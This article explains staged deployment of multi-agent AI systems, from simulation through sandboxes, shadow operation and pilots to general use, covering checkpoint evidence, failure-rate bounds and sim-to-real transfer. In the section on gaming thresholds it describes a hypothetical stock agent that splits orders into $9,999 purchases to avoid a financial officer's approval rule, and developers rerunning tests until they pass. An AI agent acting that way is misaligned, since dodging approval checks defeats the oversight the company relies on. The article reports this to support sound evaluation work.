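# Staged deployment of multi-agent AI systems from simulation to real-world use

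## Cooperative multi-agent systems and the stages of deployment

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act in a shared environment towards common or compatible goals. Staged deployment means moving such a system from a research simulation into everyday use in steps, each with a fixed limit on what the system can affect. At a checkpoint between steps, someone decides on stated evidence whether the system advances, stays at its current step or goes back. Aerospace engineers have graded new technology in a similar way since the 1970s. A multi-agent system is harder to assess than a device such as a fuel cell, because its faults can lie in how the agents affect one another, and tests of individual agents will miss those faults.

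### Two groups of agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, defines an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often to reach a set goal. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions.

Along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, 67 controllers set the speed limits shown on overhead signs and update them every 30 seconds. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how each controller has its own agent, which picks one of five limits between 30 and 70 miles per hour. The agents learned in a traffic simulator through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They all run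 the same policy but post different limits because they observe different stretches of road.

Office work is quite different. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company hires someone, and an HR agent processes the new employee while an IT agent opens accounts and a finance agent sets up payroll. Each agent consists of a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) and the software that lets it read records, send messages and operate other programs. Separate departments may well have built these agents, so they may not have trained together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats such an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the surrounding software or "harness", the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing any of these parts can change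 the agent's behaviour, so two agents with the same model may behave differently.

### The Markov game

The standard mathematical description of a group of learning agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Lloyd Shapley in 1953 and, for reinforcement learning, to Michael Littman in 1994. At each moment the environment is in some state s. On the highway that would include the position and speed of every vehicle. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, usually a small part of the state, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) gives the probability of each action aᵢ. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on all the agents' actions at once:

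P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each agent also receives a reward rᵢ. It learns to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

A highway agent observes five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is in front of the detector) at its own sensor, the same two readings for the next sign upstream, and the speed limit planned for the next sign downstream. The agents choose limits in order, starting from the sign furthest downstream, so that each can take its neighbour's choice into account. The reward penalises high limits in congested traffic and favours both a smooth slowdown ahead of a queue and high limits when the road is clear.

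In a fully cooperative game, all the agents share one team reward. If each agent also sees only its own surroundings, the model is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The highway agents each have their own reward, so their goals are compatible but not identical. The office agents' state is the company's records and messages, and their actions are calls to other programs. They fit the scheme loosely because nobody can write down the transition probabilities and a written instruction usually replaces the reward.

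The formula has a consequence that matters at every later stage. Take two agents, and ask what the world looks like to agent 1 alone. The chance that its action a₁ leads to state s′ is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | o₂) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over everything agent 2 might do. Agent 2's policy sits inside agent 1's environment. When agent 2 learns something new, agent 1 faces a different world, although the physics has stayed the same; *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this under the name of non-stationarity among the main difficulties of the field. It needs no learning to cause trouble. Suppose an IT agent opens one account for every request it receives, which works well as long as the HR agent sends one request per new employee. After an update, the HR agent sends another request each time someone corrects a form. The IT agent now opens duplicate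 accounts, with not a line of its own code altered.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

The US manual on traffic signs allows the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs in a group that slows traffic down. A sequence of 70, 60 and 50 mph complies, but 70, 50 and 30 breaks the rule with two drops of 20 mph. An inspector who looked at each sign alone would miss the violation, since every sign shows a permitted number and may even match the traffic beside it. Zhang and colleagues had built a preference for smooth slowdowns into the reward, but still allowed for the possibility that the trained agents would break the rule.

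*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point for systems whose capabilities depend on one another. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal alone can reach it together if the goal requires something from both. In the office, for example, the HR agent might be able to create employee records but not pay anyone, while the finance agent can pay anyone who has a record but cannot create one. Together, they could pay a person who does not exist. A review that checks only which single capability leads to which other one will miss this combination. The paper's counterexample is deliberately small (three capabilities, one of which needs the other two). It shows that agents that are safe alone are not guaranteed to be safe together, but it does not show how often real groups fail this way.

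A group of agents can also amplify one agent's ordinary mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that reads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A procurement agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material needed. The procurement agent would look faultless if tested alone, because it orders exactly what the forecast calls for.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, in the configuration in which they will run, over many rounds of interaction, because failures that arise from interaction need time to develop and spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers to look for behaviour that arises from interaction even when every agent has passed its own safety evaluation. The most faithful place to test a whole group is the real setting,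 but its mistakes there can hurt people, so staged deployment approaches that setting gradually.

### Five stages

No single standard defines the stages. The five below are a working synthesis of published schemes and actual deployments, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what becomes real for the first time at each.

In simulation, the agents are real but everything they observe and affect is modeled. The highway agents trained as a group of eight on a simulated seven-mile stretch, and then 34 at a time controlled a simulated copy of the westbound road. This is already closed-loop operation, meaning that the agents' decisions change the environment they then observe. A simulated crash causes no harm, and the testers can run the same morning again. But they cannot learn the size of the reality gap, the difference between the system's behavior in simulation and in the real setting.

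In the next stage, agents use realistic interfaces or physical hardware, but their environment is still artificial. A team of office agents enters a sandbox, a contained and monitored environment where it uses realistic copies of tools instead of the real ones. The payroll program, for example, has the same commands, permissions and error messages as the company's own but is not connected to a bank. Agents that control machines go to a testbed, such as a miniature road network, where they run on physical hardware with its delays and lost messages.

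In shadow operation, the agents receive live data, such as sensor readings or hiring requests, and the system logs their decisions without carrying them out. Engineers also call this open-loop testing. It exposes the agents to broken sensors and strange requests that no simulator's designer thought of. In one respect, though, it is less realistic than simulation, because the agents' decisions don't affect what happens next. Drivers can't respond to a speed limit that is only logged, and whatever already controls the signs continues to shape the traffic that the agents see. Office agents may also need the results of each other's work. If the HR agent's new employee record exists only in the log, the IT agent has no employee to open an account for. Testers can give it a pretend record, but then part of the test is a simulation again.

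In a pilot, the agents' decisions have real consequences, such as a driver slowing down or a new employee getting paid. Limits on place, scale, permissions or duration keep the damage small, and people supervise the agents more closely than they will later. Zhu and Cai describe a range of authority, from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions that a person approves, to making changes directly. A pilot can begin at the cautious end. However, the extra supervision can weaken the evidence a pilot provides. Reid and colleagues point out that people who intervene often may hide coordination faults that will appear once they step back.

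General use removes the special supervision and adds scale, which can expose rarer faults. A fault that occurs once in a million decisions will most likely never appear in a pilot of ten thousand. The highway system made about 34 million decisions in its first six months, enough for such a fault to occur about 34 times.

The model may stay the same throughout this sequence while the harness, environment and authority around it change. So in Zhu and Cai's terms, the system that enters a stage always differs somewhat from the one that passed the previous checkpoint.

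Real projects rarely go through the stages in order, and the boundaries between stages are not sharp. The published highway pipeline had no miniature-road stage, and it returned the algorithm for rework whenever tests on live data showed unsatisfactory behaviour. A pilot in which a team of office agents only makes recommendations is close to shadow operation, except that a person may act on the recommendations.

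### Where the stages come from

Most such schemes descend from NASA's scale of technology readiness levels. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels, which were formally defined only in 1989, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. The scale runs from a basic principle that has been observed and reported (level 1) to a product that has worked on an actual mission (level 9). In between, the technology moves from the laboratory (level 4) to a "relevant" environment (levels 5 and 6) and then to the operational one (level 7). *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* lists an exit condition for each level, and from level 4 to level 8 the condition includes documented test results that agree with analytical predictions. This requirement is hard to apply to learning agents. An engineer can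 calculate beforehand what a fuel cell should deliver, but for 67 agents with a learned policy, the nearest thing to a prediction is usually the output of a simulator whose accuracy is also in doubt.

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data. Their levels run from 0 to 9, and a project must pass a review to move from one to the next. The review panel grows from the head of the research group alone at level 0 to representatives of all the stakeholders at level 8. They place shadow testing and canary testing, the release of a new version to a small part of its users, at level 8, which they call "flight-ready". They also observe that much of industry skips the middle levels and pushes models straight to deployment.

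Both schemes measure how finished the technology is. Reid and colleagues instead order their stages by how much harm the system could do if it failed. The four stages are simulations and probing, sandboxed testing, pilot programs, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage is supposed to check the findings of the one before, and a discrepancy is a reason to investigate before going on. Of the schemes compared here, only theirs was written specifically for groups of agents.

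Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, identify the assumption that each stage gives up. An offline benchmark assumes that the system's actions do not affect its next inputs. Simulation drops that assumption but introduces errors from the simulated world. Connecting the deployed software to the simulated world (software-in-the-loop) reveals integration faults, and connecting real devices (hardware-in-the-loop) reveals timing faults, at the risk of physical damage. A supervised field trial exposes the system to real operating conditions while restricting its authority. Continuous monitoring drops the last assumption, that the world will stay as it was on the day of release. On their account, a later stage does not replace an earlier one. In their example, a field trial cannot recover a software timing fault that nobody logged, and a simulation cannot establish how fast a physical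 relay responds.

The schemes line up only roughly:

| Stage | What first becomes real | NASA | Lavin and colleagues | Reid and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents themselves | Level 3 | Level 2 | Simulations and probing | Offline benchmark, simulation |
| Sandbox or testbed | Interfaces and hardware | Levels 4–6 | No close match; levels 3–7 cover engineering and integration | Sandboxed testing | Software- and hardware-in-the-loop |
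| Shadow operation | Live data | None | Part of level 8 | None | None |
| Pilot | Consequences | Levels 7–8 | Part of level 8 | Pilot programs | Supervised field trial |
| General use | Scale | Level 9 | Level 9 | Full deployment with monitoring | Continuous monitoring |

The row for shadow operation has the fewest entries. Only Lavin and colleagues name it, as one test among several, while the highway project made it a separate step. It should be a separate stage because it is the only one that exposes a system to real-world data at almost no risk to anyone.

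The two readiness scales also differ in how they treat improvements to a working system. NASA treats a major improvement to an operational fuel cell as a new idea that starts again at level 1, while the old design stays at level 9. Lavin and colleagues send any changed component of a deployed system back to level 7 or earlier. This return, which they call a "switchback", is stricter than another round of training because the technology loses its level and has to pass the intervening reviews again. Going back to the beginning after every change would be unworkable because machine-learning products change so often.

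Lavin and colleagues' framework also sets a system's level at the lowest level among its components. This is a sensible upper limit, since one immature component should hold back the whole system, but it is not enough to show that a group of agents is ready. All 67 highway agents run the same policy, so they would all have the same level, and the rule would assign that level to the group whether the signs read 70, 60, 50 or 70, 50, 30. Lavin and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a waste-sorting application. They could skip the early levels because most of the components had already been proven in other projects, but combining those components created many new difficulties.

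## What evidence a checkpoint should require

At a checkpoint, evaluators must judge whether a particular group of agents, in a particular configuration, is fit for the next stage. A readiness level grades only the technology in general, and there is no accepted standard for judging a specific system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that developers of language-model agents decide project by project when they have tested enough and how many failures they will accept. The outline of a defensible procedure is still fairly clear. Evaluators state the claim about the next stage, list the assumptions behind it, fix the thresholds and then collect the evidence, all before deciding whether to advance the system, hold it where it is or send it back.

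### From a claim to a decision

Suppose the company with the HR, IT and finance agents wants to move them from a sandbox to a pilot. It could claim that, for three months at one office, the agents will onboard up to 200 new employees without paying anyone who isn't entitled to the money. This is a better claim than "the agents are safe", because nobody could say which test result would contradict something that vague.

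Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for such claims. In sandbox S, under assumptions Λ, with interventions I and measurement procedure M, system U has property P over the set of tests C that the testers actually ran, with a qualification Q for the uncertainty. These observations support a deployment claim D only as far as Λ justifies. The useful part is the gap between P and D. Here P is "the agents paid no ineligible person in the sandbox runs", while D is about real employees and real money. Only the assumptions connect the two, and Singh and colleagues sort them into six kinds:

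| Assumption | What the onboarding claim takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The copied payroll program rejects and delays payments as the real one does |
| Coverage | The runs included corrected forms, rehired staff and two people with the same name |
| Observability | The logs hold every message between the agents, including repeats |
| Containment | No agent in the sandbox can reach a real bank account |
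| Transfer | Real requests are enough like the test requests for the results to carry over |
| Governance | A named reviewer sees the whole record, including the failed runs |

A written list of assumptions lets critics challenge specific ones. For example, anyone who remembers the IT agent that opened duplicate accounts can ask whether the runs included a corrected form. If they did not, the coverage assumption fails.

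The thresholds depend on what the testers count. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots that works equally well for office software, sorts trials into safe successes, safe failures, unsafe successes and unsafe failures. A plain completion rate doesn't distinguish safe successes from unsafe ones, such as a run in which a new employee gets paid on time because the finance agent skipped an approval. The framework's main measure is therefore the share of all trials in which the system finishes the task without an unacceptable violation. The company might require 90% on that measure and, separately, no payment to an ineligible person in any run. It needs both thresholds because agents that refuse every request would meet the second, and agents that occasionally pay an ineligible person could still meet the first.

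Developers should fix these numbers and the decision rule before testing, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a threshold that those results meet. The company could advance the agents if they meet every threshold and no assumption has failed, hold them if evidence is missing (for example, if half the logs are incomplete), and send them back if they miss a threshold or an assumption proves false. Singh and colleagues also want each hand-off to name the assumption that the next stage will test and the controls that will limit the damage if it is wrong.

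### The weakest necessary evidence

Test results usually arrive as a mixture of good and bad, and it is tempting to average them. Singh and colleagues rule this out. They grade the evidence for a claim on up to fifteen dimensions, each Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, and treat unclear evidence as Absent. The claim can then be no stronger than its weakest necessary support:

L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

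Here e(d) is the grade on dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself defeat the argument for D.

For the onboarding claim, suppose the testers kept complete logs and can rerun everything, so observability and reproducibility are both Strong. They did not try feeding the agents malicious documents, so evidence on attacks is Weak. Evidence that sandbox results carry over to real employees is also Weak. Nobody has checked whether the permission system would hold if the agents had real credentials, so evidence of containment is Absent. The whole claim is therefore graded Absent, and another ten thousand sandbox runs would not change that. Singh and colleagues give the same grade to a similar claim, that high scores in the test environments WebArena and ToolSandbox show that agents can safely use real accounts.

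A test of the permission system might raise the containment rating to Moderate, but the claim would rise only to Weak until both the attack evidence and the transfer evidence improved. The company could also make a narrower claim, that the agents complete onboarding tasks under the sandbox's own permissions. The evidence for that claim may already be Strong, but the claim would not justify beginning a pilot.

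Applied too literally, the rule would make pilots impossible, since the best evidence of transfer comes from the pilot itself. One solution is to change the safety claim by adding a guard, a fixed rule outside the agents that blocks an unacceptable action. If the payroll program refuses to pay anyone without a signed contract on file, the safety claim depends far more on that rule than on the agents' judgement. Singh and colleagues accept this argument only if the guard is supported by its own evidence and does not depend on what it is guarding against. An HR agent that can add contracts to the file would defeat this guard, because it could add one for the invented employee.

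Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has limits. It ranks strength but does not give a probability of harm, and Strong grades on every dimension do not prove that the evidence is jointly sufficient. That is a drawback for groups of agents, whose worst faults may lie in a combination that no single dimension describes. Someone also has to choose the necessary dimensions, and leaving out containment, for example, would improve the grade of the onboarding claim. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but deciding what is necessary still takes judgement, so the reasoning has to be open to inspection.

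A safety case is a structured argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it, usually through smaller claims. For the onboarding agents, one smaller claim should be that no combination of permissions lets them, as a group, both create a record for a person and pay that person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, which uses the broader term "assurance case", warns against pooling evidence without checking whether it is independent. If all three office agents use the same language model, they may all pass their tests and still share a weakness that no test covered. A safety case can still be a bad argument, but its structure lets a reviewer identify the step that fails.

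### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can run perfectly and still support the wrong conclusion. Reid and colleagues distinguish five types of validity, adapted from earlier work on measurement.

A test has content validity if it covers the relevant cases. A coordination test that gives every agent full information and unlimited time lacks content validity if the real agents will work from partial records against a payroll deadline.

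A measurement has construct validity if it captures the intended property. Reid and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that measures coordination by counting messages that express agreement. Agents that all agreed on the wrong payroll date would score highly. This is a realistic worry because language-model agents tend to go along with one another's errors.

A test has criterion validity if its scores track a trusted standard or a real outcome. For example, progress on simple coding tasks might predict success on the harder ones that a team of coding agents will face. For the onboarding agents, the company could check whether versions that do better in the sandbox also make fewer mistakes in the pilot. It can only do this once it has pilot results, which is a good reason to keep the scores from every stage.

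When a system moves to a new stage, the most direct concern is external validity, which is whether test results hold outside the test. An agent that behaves greedily in a prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other, might not be greedy when it negotiates over a real budget.

Consequential validity concerns what happens if people act on a test that is wrong. If a benchmark misses a critical failure and a company uses it to justify deployment, the benchmark does more harm than having no benchmark. A mistake in a test that only helps developers find bugs does much less harm.

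More runs do not help with most of these problems. Ten thousand repetitions of the agreement-counting benchmark would measure agreement very precisely.

When a simulation has weak external validity, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying its failure rate by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment. For example, if a system fails in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs, a factor of 5 raises the estimate from 0.2% to 1%. Reid and colleagues recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting, but they don't specify values.

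Developers have to use judgement to choose the factor by which they multiply the simulated failure rate, and their choice can decide whether the agents advance. If the checkpoint allows a failure rate of 0.5% and the agents fail in 0.2% of simulated runs, a factor of 2 gives 0.4% and they advance, while a factor of 3 gives 0.6% and they don't. Developers can do somewhat better by looking at their own history. If the previous version failed in 0.2% of simulated runs and 0.8% of pilot runs, 4 is a reasonable starting point, though it comes from one version and probably a handful of failures. At a minimum, they should choose the factor before they see the new version's simulation results.

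The factor also accounts only for the same failures occurring more often, but the real setting may produce failures that the simulator cannot. If the simulation produced no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. Applying the factor to an upper bound on the failure rate, instead of the observed rate, avoids the zero estimate.

### How many runs are enough

Let p be the chance that a single run fails. If n runs are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

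(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without failing. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate itself.

The word "independent" does most of the work here. Suppose the 3,000 records come from 100 runs of a 30-agent team. Within a run, the agents read one another's messages and build on one another's results, so one misread chart at the start can spoil the work of all 30. In that case the independent unit may be the team run. Then n is 100, and the bound is about 3%. The safety factor widens the gap in absolute terms:

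| What counts as one run | n | 95% upper bound | With a safety factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's record | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| One run of the whole team | 100 | 3% | 15% |

The same log files can therefore give an upper bound of one failure in 200 or about one in seven, depending on whether developers count agent records or team runs. Counting agent records may be fair if the agents hardly interact, but logs without failures cannot show whether failures come in clusters. Developers should count team runs unless they have a separate argument that failures are independent, especially since the claim at the checkpoint is about the team. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would need 3,000 team runs without a failure, which would produce 90,000 agent records.

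Even team runs may be less independent than they look, since a hundred runs could be ten scenarios with small variations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated cases by the mechanism that causes the failure, so that variants are not counted as additional coverage. Reid and colleagues consider an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool to be effectively a different agent, so the count of test runs would restart at zero after either change.

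The testers also have to notice failures. Thousands of long logs are too many for people to read, so developers often have another language model judge them. Reid and colleagues advise checking this judge against human readers on a representative sample, and again whenever the tasks, agents or judge change. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 3,000 runs with no reported failure support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

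Requiring a test with no failures can also hold back systems that deserve to advance. A team of agents that fails in 0.05% of its runs, half the permitted rate of 0.1%, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so it would usually be held back. Developers can reduce this problem by planning a longer test that allows a few failures. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, so they would need roughly 4,750 runs to stay at 0.1%. But they can't plan for 3,000 clean runs, see a failure and then decide to allow one.

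### Harms too rare to test for

Some harms are so serious that even a 0.1% rate is far too high, and showing that the rate is low enough takes far more testing. In the best-known example, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research institute RAND Corporation, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

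That case is optimistic because it assumes no deaths. If the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take around 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. Common harms are much easier to test for. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the vehicles match that rate. The fleet could drive that far in about two months.

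Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing had to be combined with other methods, such as simulation and pilots, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. Their result depends largely on fleet size. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them, so the evidence about the rarest harms arrives after the public has accepted the risk.

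Ten years later, Waymo had almost covered that distance. The company, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, almost ten times as many as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. By Waymo's count, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were reduced by 95%, to about 3 from the 58 expected at the human rate.

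This is strong evidence for harms of that frequency, but Waymo still does not compare deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths over 271 million miles. Under the 3/n bound, even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of significance at the 95% level.

These numbers come from the company itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has also studied about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than for human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The IIHS comparison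 involved some judgement, because researchers for the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of the driverless crashes and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported them. The results also varied by city. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. A checkpoint for a new city should therefore not rely on the average alone.

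The aggregate crash record also cannot show whether a new version of the software is ready, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. Splitting them up would leave too few for each release. The comparison leaves out freeways and counts crashes per vehicle, so a fault that stopped many cars at once without causing crashes would hardly show up. Waymo seems right to base its release decisions on a safety case and other internal criteria, and to use the crash record afterwards to check that this process works.

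The choice of unit can also make a comparison misleading. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous to anyone who compared its rate with the human figure of one crash in 200 miles.

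Most groups of agents have nothing close to 271 million miles of experience. Testers can look for rare failures directly by cutting communication between agents or planting a faulty one, which Reid and colleagues prefer to endless repetition under normal conditions. These tests can show that a disaster is possible and how it would unfold, but testers cannot use them to estimate how often it would happen, because they chose the conditions themselves. For the worst harms, a checkpoint therefore has to rely more on limiting what the agents can do than on estimating how rarely those harms would occur.

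### Gaming the threshold

Once developers know the threshold, they can tune their agents to the test, and Singh and colleagues note that repeated exposure to public tasks rewards familiarity with those tasks. More simply, developers can repeat the test until the system passes. A system with a 5% chance of passing has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a report that mentions only the last attempt would leave out the earlier failures.

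The agents may find loopholes without anyone intending them to. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer in which one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to save cash. The cash agent requires the chief financial officer to approve every order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. Every purchase complies with the rule, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

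Making the test harder to anticipate is better than abandoning fixed thresholds, because without them the decision tends to go to whoever most wants to launch. Singh and colleagues propose private or rotating scenarios, retests by independent groups, and a comparison of public and private scores, since a large gap suggests that the developers have fitted their system to the public test. Reid and colleagues want the people who attack the system to be independent of the developers, or at least to have incentives to find real faults. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, independence matters most where developers would otherwise choose the scenarios or rule on ambiguous results.

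Outsiders cannot easily reproduce hidden tests, and every result that developers see reveals a little about their contents, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Keeping a test hidden also doesn't fix a bad measure. The stock agent would pass a hidden test that checked only for unapproved orders above $10,000, so testers would have to add up what it spent to catch it.

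## From simulation to physical testbeds

Putting a low upper bound on a team's failure rate requires thousands of runs, which a simulator can supply. Physical runs are much scarcer, with between 3 and 30 per condition in the robot studies described below. Developers therefore have to find as many faults as they can in simulation, then use a few physical runs to learn how far to trust the simulation results.

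### Testing a team in simulation

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) simulated a warehouse where mobile robots carry goods along shared aisles. They modeled it as a grid on which each robot moves one square or waits at every step. They divided the robots into fixed groups, each with a coordinator that exchanges messages with other groups about where their robots are. The tests varied team size, the robots' goals and the communication conditions.

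Team size needs its own series of runs because the number of interactions grows faster than the number of robots. If every robot reports to every other, N robots send N(N − 1) reports per step, which is 380 for 20 robots and 9,900 for 100. Grouping the robots reduces this to at most N(Z − 1), where Z is the number of groups, so 100 robots in five groups would send no more than 400.

When a message fails to arrive, a small neural network predicts its contents from earlier messages. A safety filter then works out every square each neighbouring robot could reach in one step and rejects moves that might conflict. If it finds no acceptable move, it applies a fixed fallback. The filter also relies on the predicted positions, so after a long outage it may be checking the wrong squares. Testers should therefore try long bursts of lost messages as well as random losses at the same average rate.

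In the simulation, messages also disappear only between groups, and each coordinator always knows where its own robots are. Testers can break these assumptions in a fault test by stopping a robot mid-aisle, freezing a position reading or restarting a coordinator halfway through a job. For each fault, they should record deliveries as well as collisions, so that a team of robots cannot pass by standing still.

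Each combination of team size, loss rate and fault needs repeated runs with new starting positions and random seeds. Four team sizes, four loss rates and six faults make 96 combinations, and running each one 100 times takes 9,600 runs, which is feasible only in simulation.

Developers can train the agents on these faults or save some for testing. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) treats delays in sensing and acting as part of the reality gap and saves them for testing the finished policy, so the robots have to cope with something they weren't trained on. This is a harder test and probably a more informative one, because the real setting will contain faults that nobody thought to train for.

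### Domain randomisation

A policy trained in one fixed simulator tends to exploit details that are true only there. Domain randomisation counters this by varying the simulator's parameters during training, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range of variations. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) distinguishes randomising what the agent sees, such as lighting and textures, from randomising how things move, such as masses and friction. An alternative is system identification, building a precise mathematical model of the real machine. But a robot's physical parameters change with temperature, humidity and wear, so the model can go out of date.

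An early test of domain randomisation on a team took place in Duckietown, a miniature town for small two-wheeled robots. In *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real*, Candela, Parada and colleagues (2022) had three robots drive around a track with three parked cars in the way. They trained one policy without randomisation, one with a medium amount and one with a high amount. For the motor gain, normally 1, medium meant a random value between 0.8 and 1.2, and high meant one between 0.5 and 1.5. They then ran each policy, along with a rule-based controller, 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real robots.

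All the policies did worse on the real track than in simulation. The one without randomisation earned the highest reward in simulation but the lowest of the three learned policies on the real track, so selecting on simulated reward alone at a checkpoint would have led to the wrong choice. The policy with medium randomisation did better than the one with high randomisation, which drove slowly and too cautiously. On average, the randomised policies earned 1.85 times the reward of the rule-based controller.

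Candela and colleagues trained only one policy at each level of randomisation, so the advantage of medium over high could partly be luck. A more basic limit is that all five randomised parameters described a single robot's motors or steering. None represented robots acting out of step with one another, which Candela and colleagues listed as a cause of the reality gap.

How well trained agents perform on real robots can depend heavily on which parts of the simulator are randomised. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of humanoid robots to play soccer in a crude simulator that represented them as moving rectangles. The real robots then scored in 50 of 60 trials, ten from each of six starting arrangements. When the researchers trained the agents without random noise in how the ball moved after touching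 a robot, the success rate fell to 17 of 60. Without that noise, pushing the ball was perfectly reliable in the simulator, so the agents hardly learned to kick it.

Making the simulation more realistic sometimes lowered performance. The successful version trained with simulated robots about four times their true size, and correcting the size reduced the score to 31 of 60. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the oversized robots learned to keep their distance from others.

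Randomisation can vary only what the simulator contains. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *IDEA* that this may be why randomisation did worst of the four methods they tried on two real ground vehicles, with 14 successes in 40 trials against 36 for their own method. Randomising more parameters does not fully solve the problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* that a team also needs randomised relations between its members, so the number of parameters grows with the team, and that too much variation makes the policy overcautious.

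### Agents out of step

Most training simulators move all the agents at once, as in a Markov game, but real machines finish their actions at different times. In work by Zhao and colleagues, robots carry blocks and ramps to build structures. Moving forward by one block might take a robot a second from a standstill but less if it is already rolling. One robot can start its next action before its partner has finished, which puts the team in situations that never came up in training.

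Zhao and colleagues reproduced this in a slower, more realistic simulator. Success on a cooperative building task fell from 97% in the training simulator to 47% in the realistic one. Domain randomisation alone raised it only to 50%. Starting some training runs from awkward situations that had arisen in the realistic simulator raised it to 67%, and combining both methods raised it to 77%. Results varied a lot between repetitions, so the difference between 47% and 50% is not meaningful, and part of the initial fall may come from the realistic simulator's continuous movement. Still, it is encouraging that developers could find such a large problem before using a real robot.

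Liu and colleagues write that agents can act out of sync because their clocks drift, their sensors are slow, their onboard computers run at different speeds, and their communication is delayed. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) adds that when an agent receives another agent's position, that position may already be out of date.

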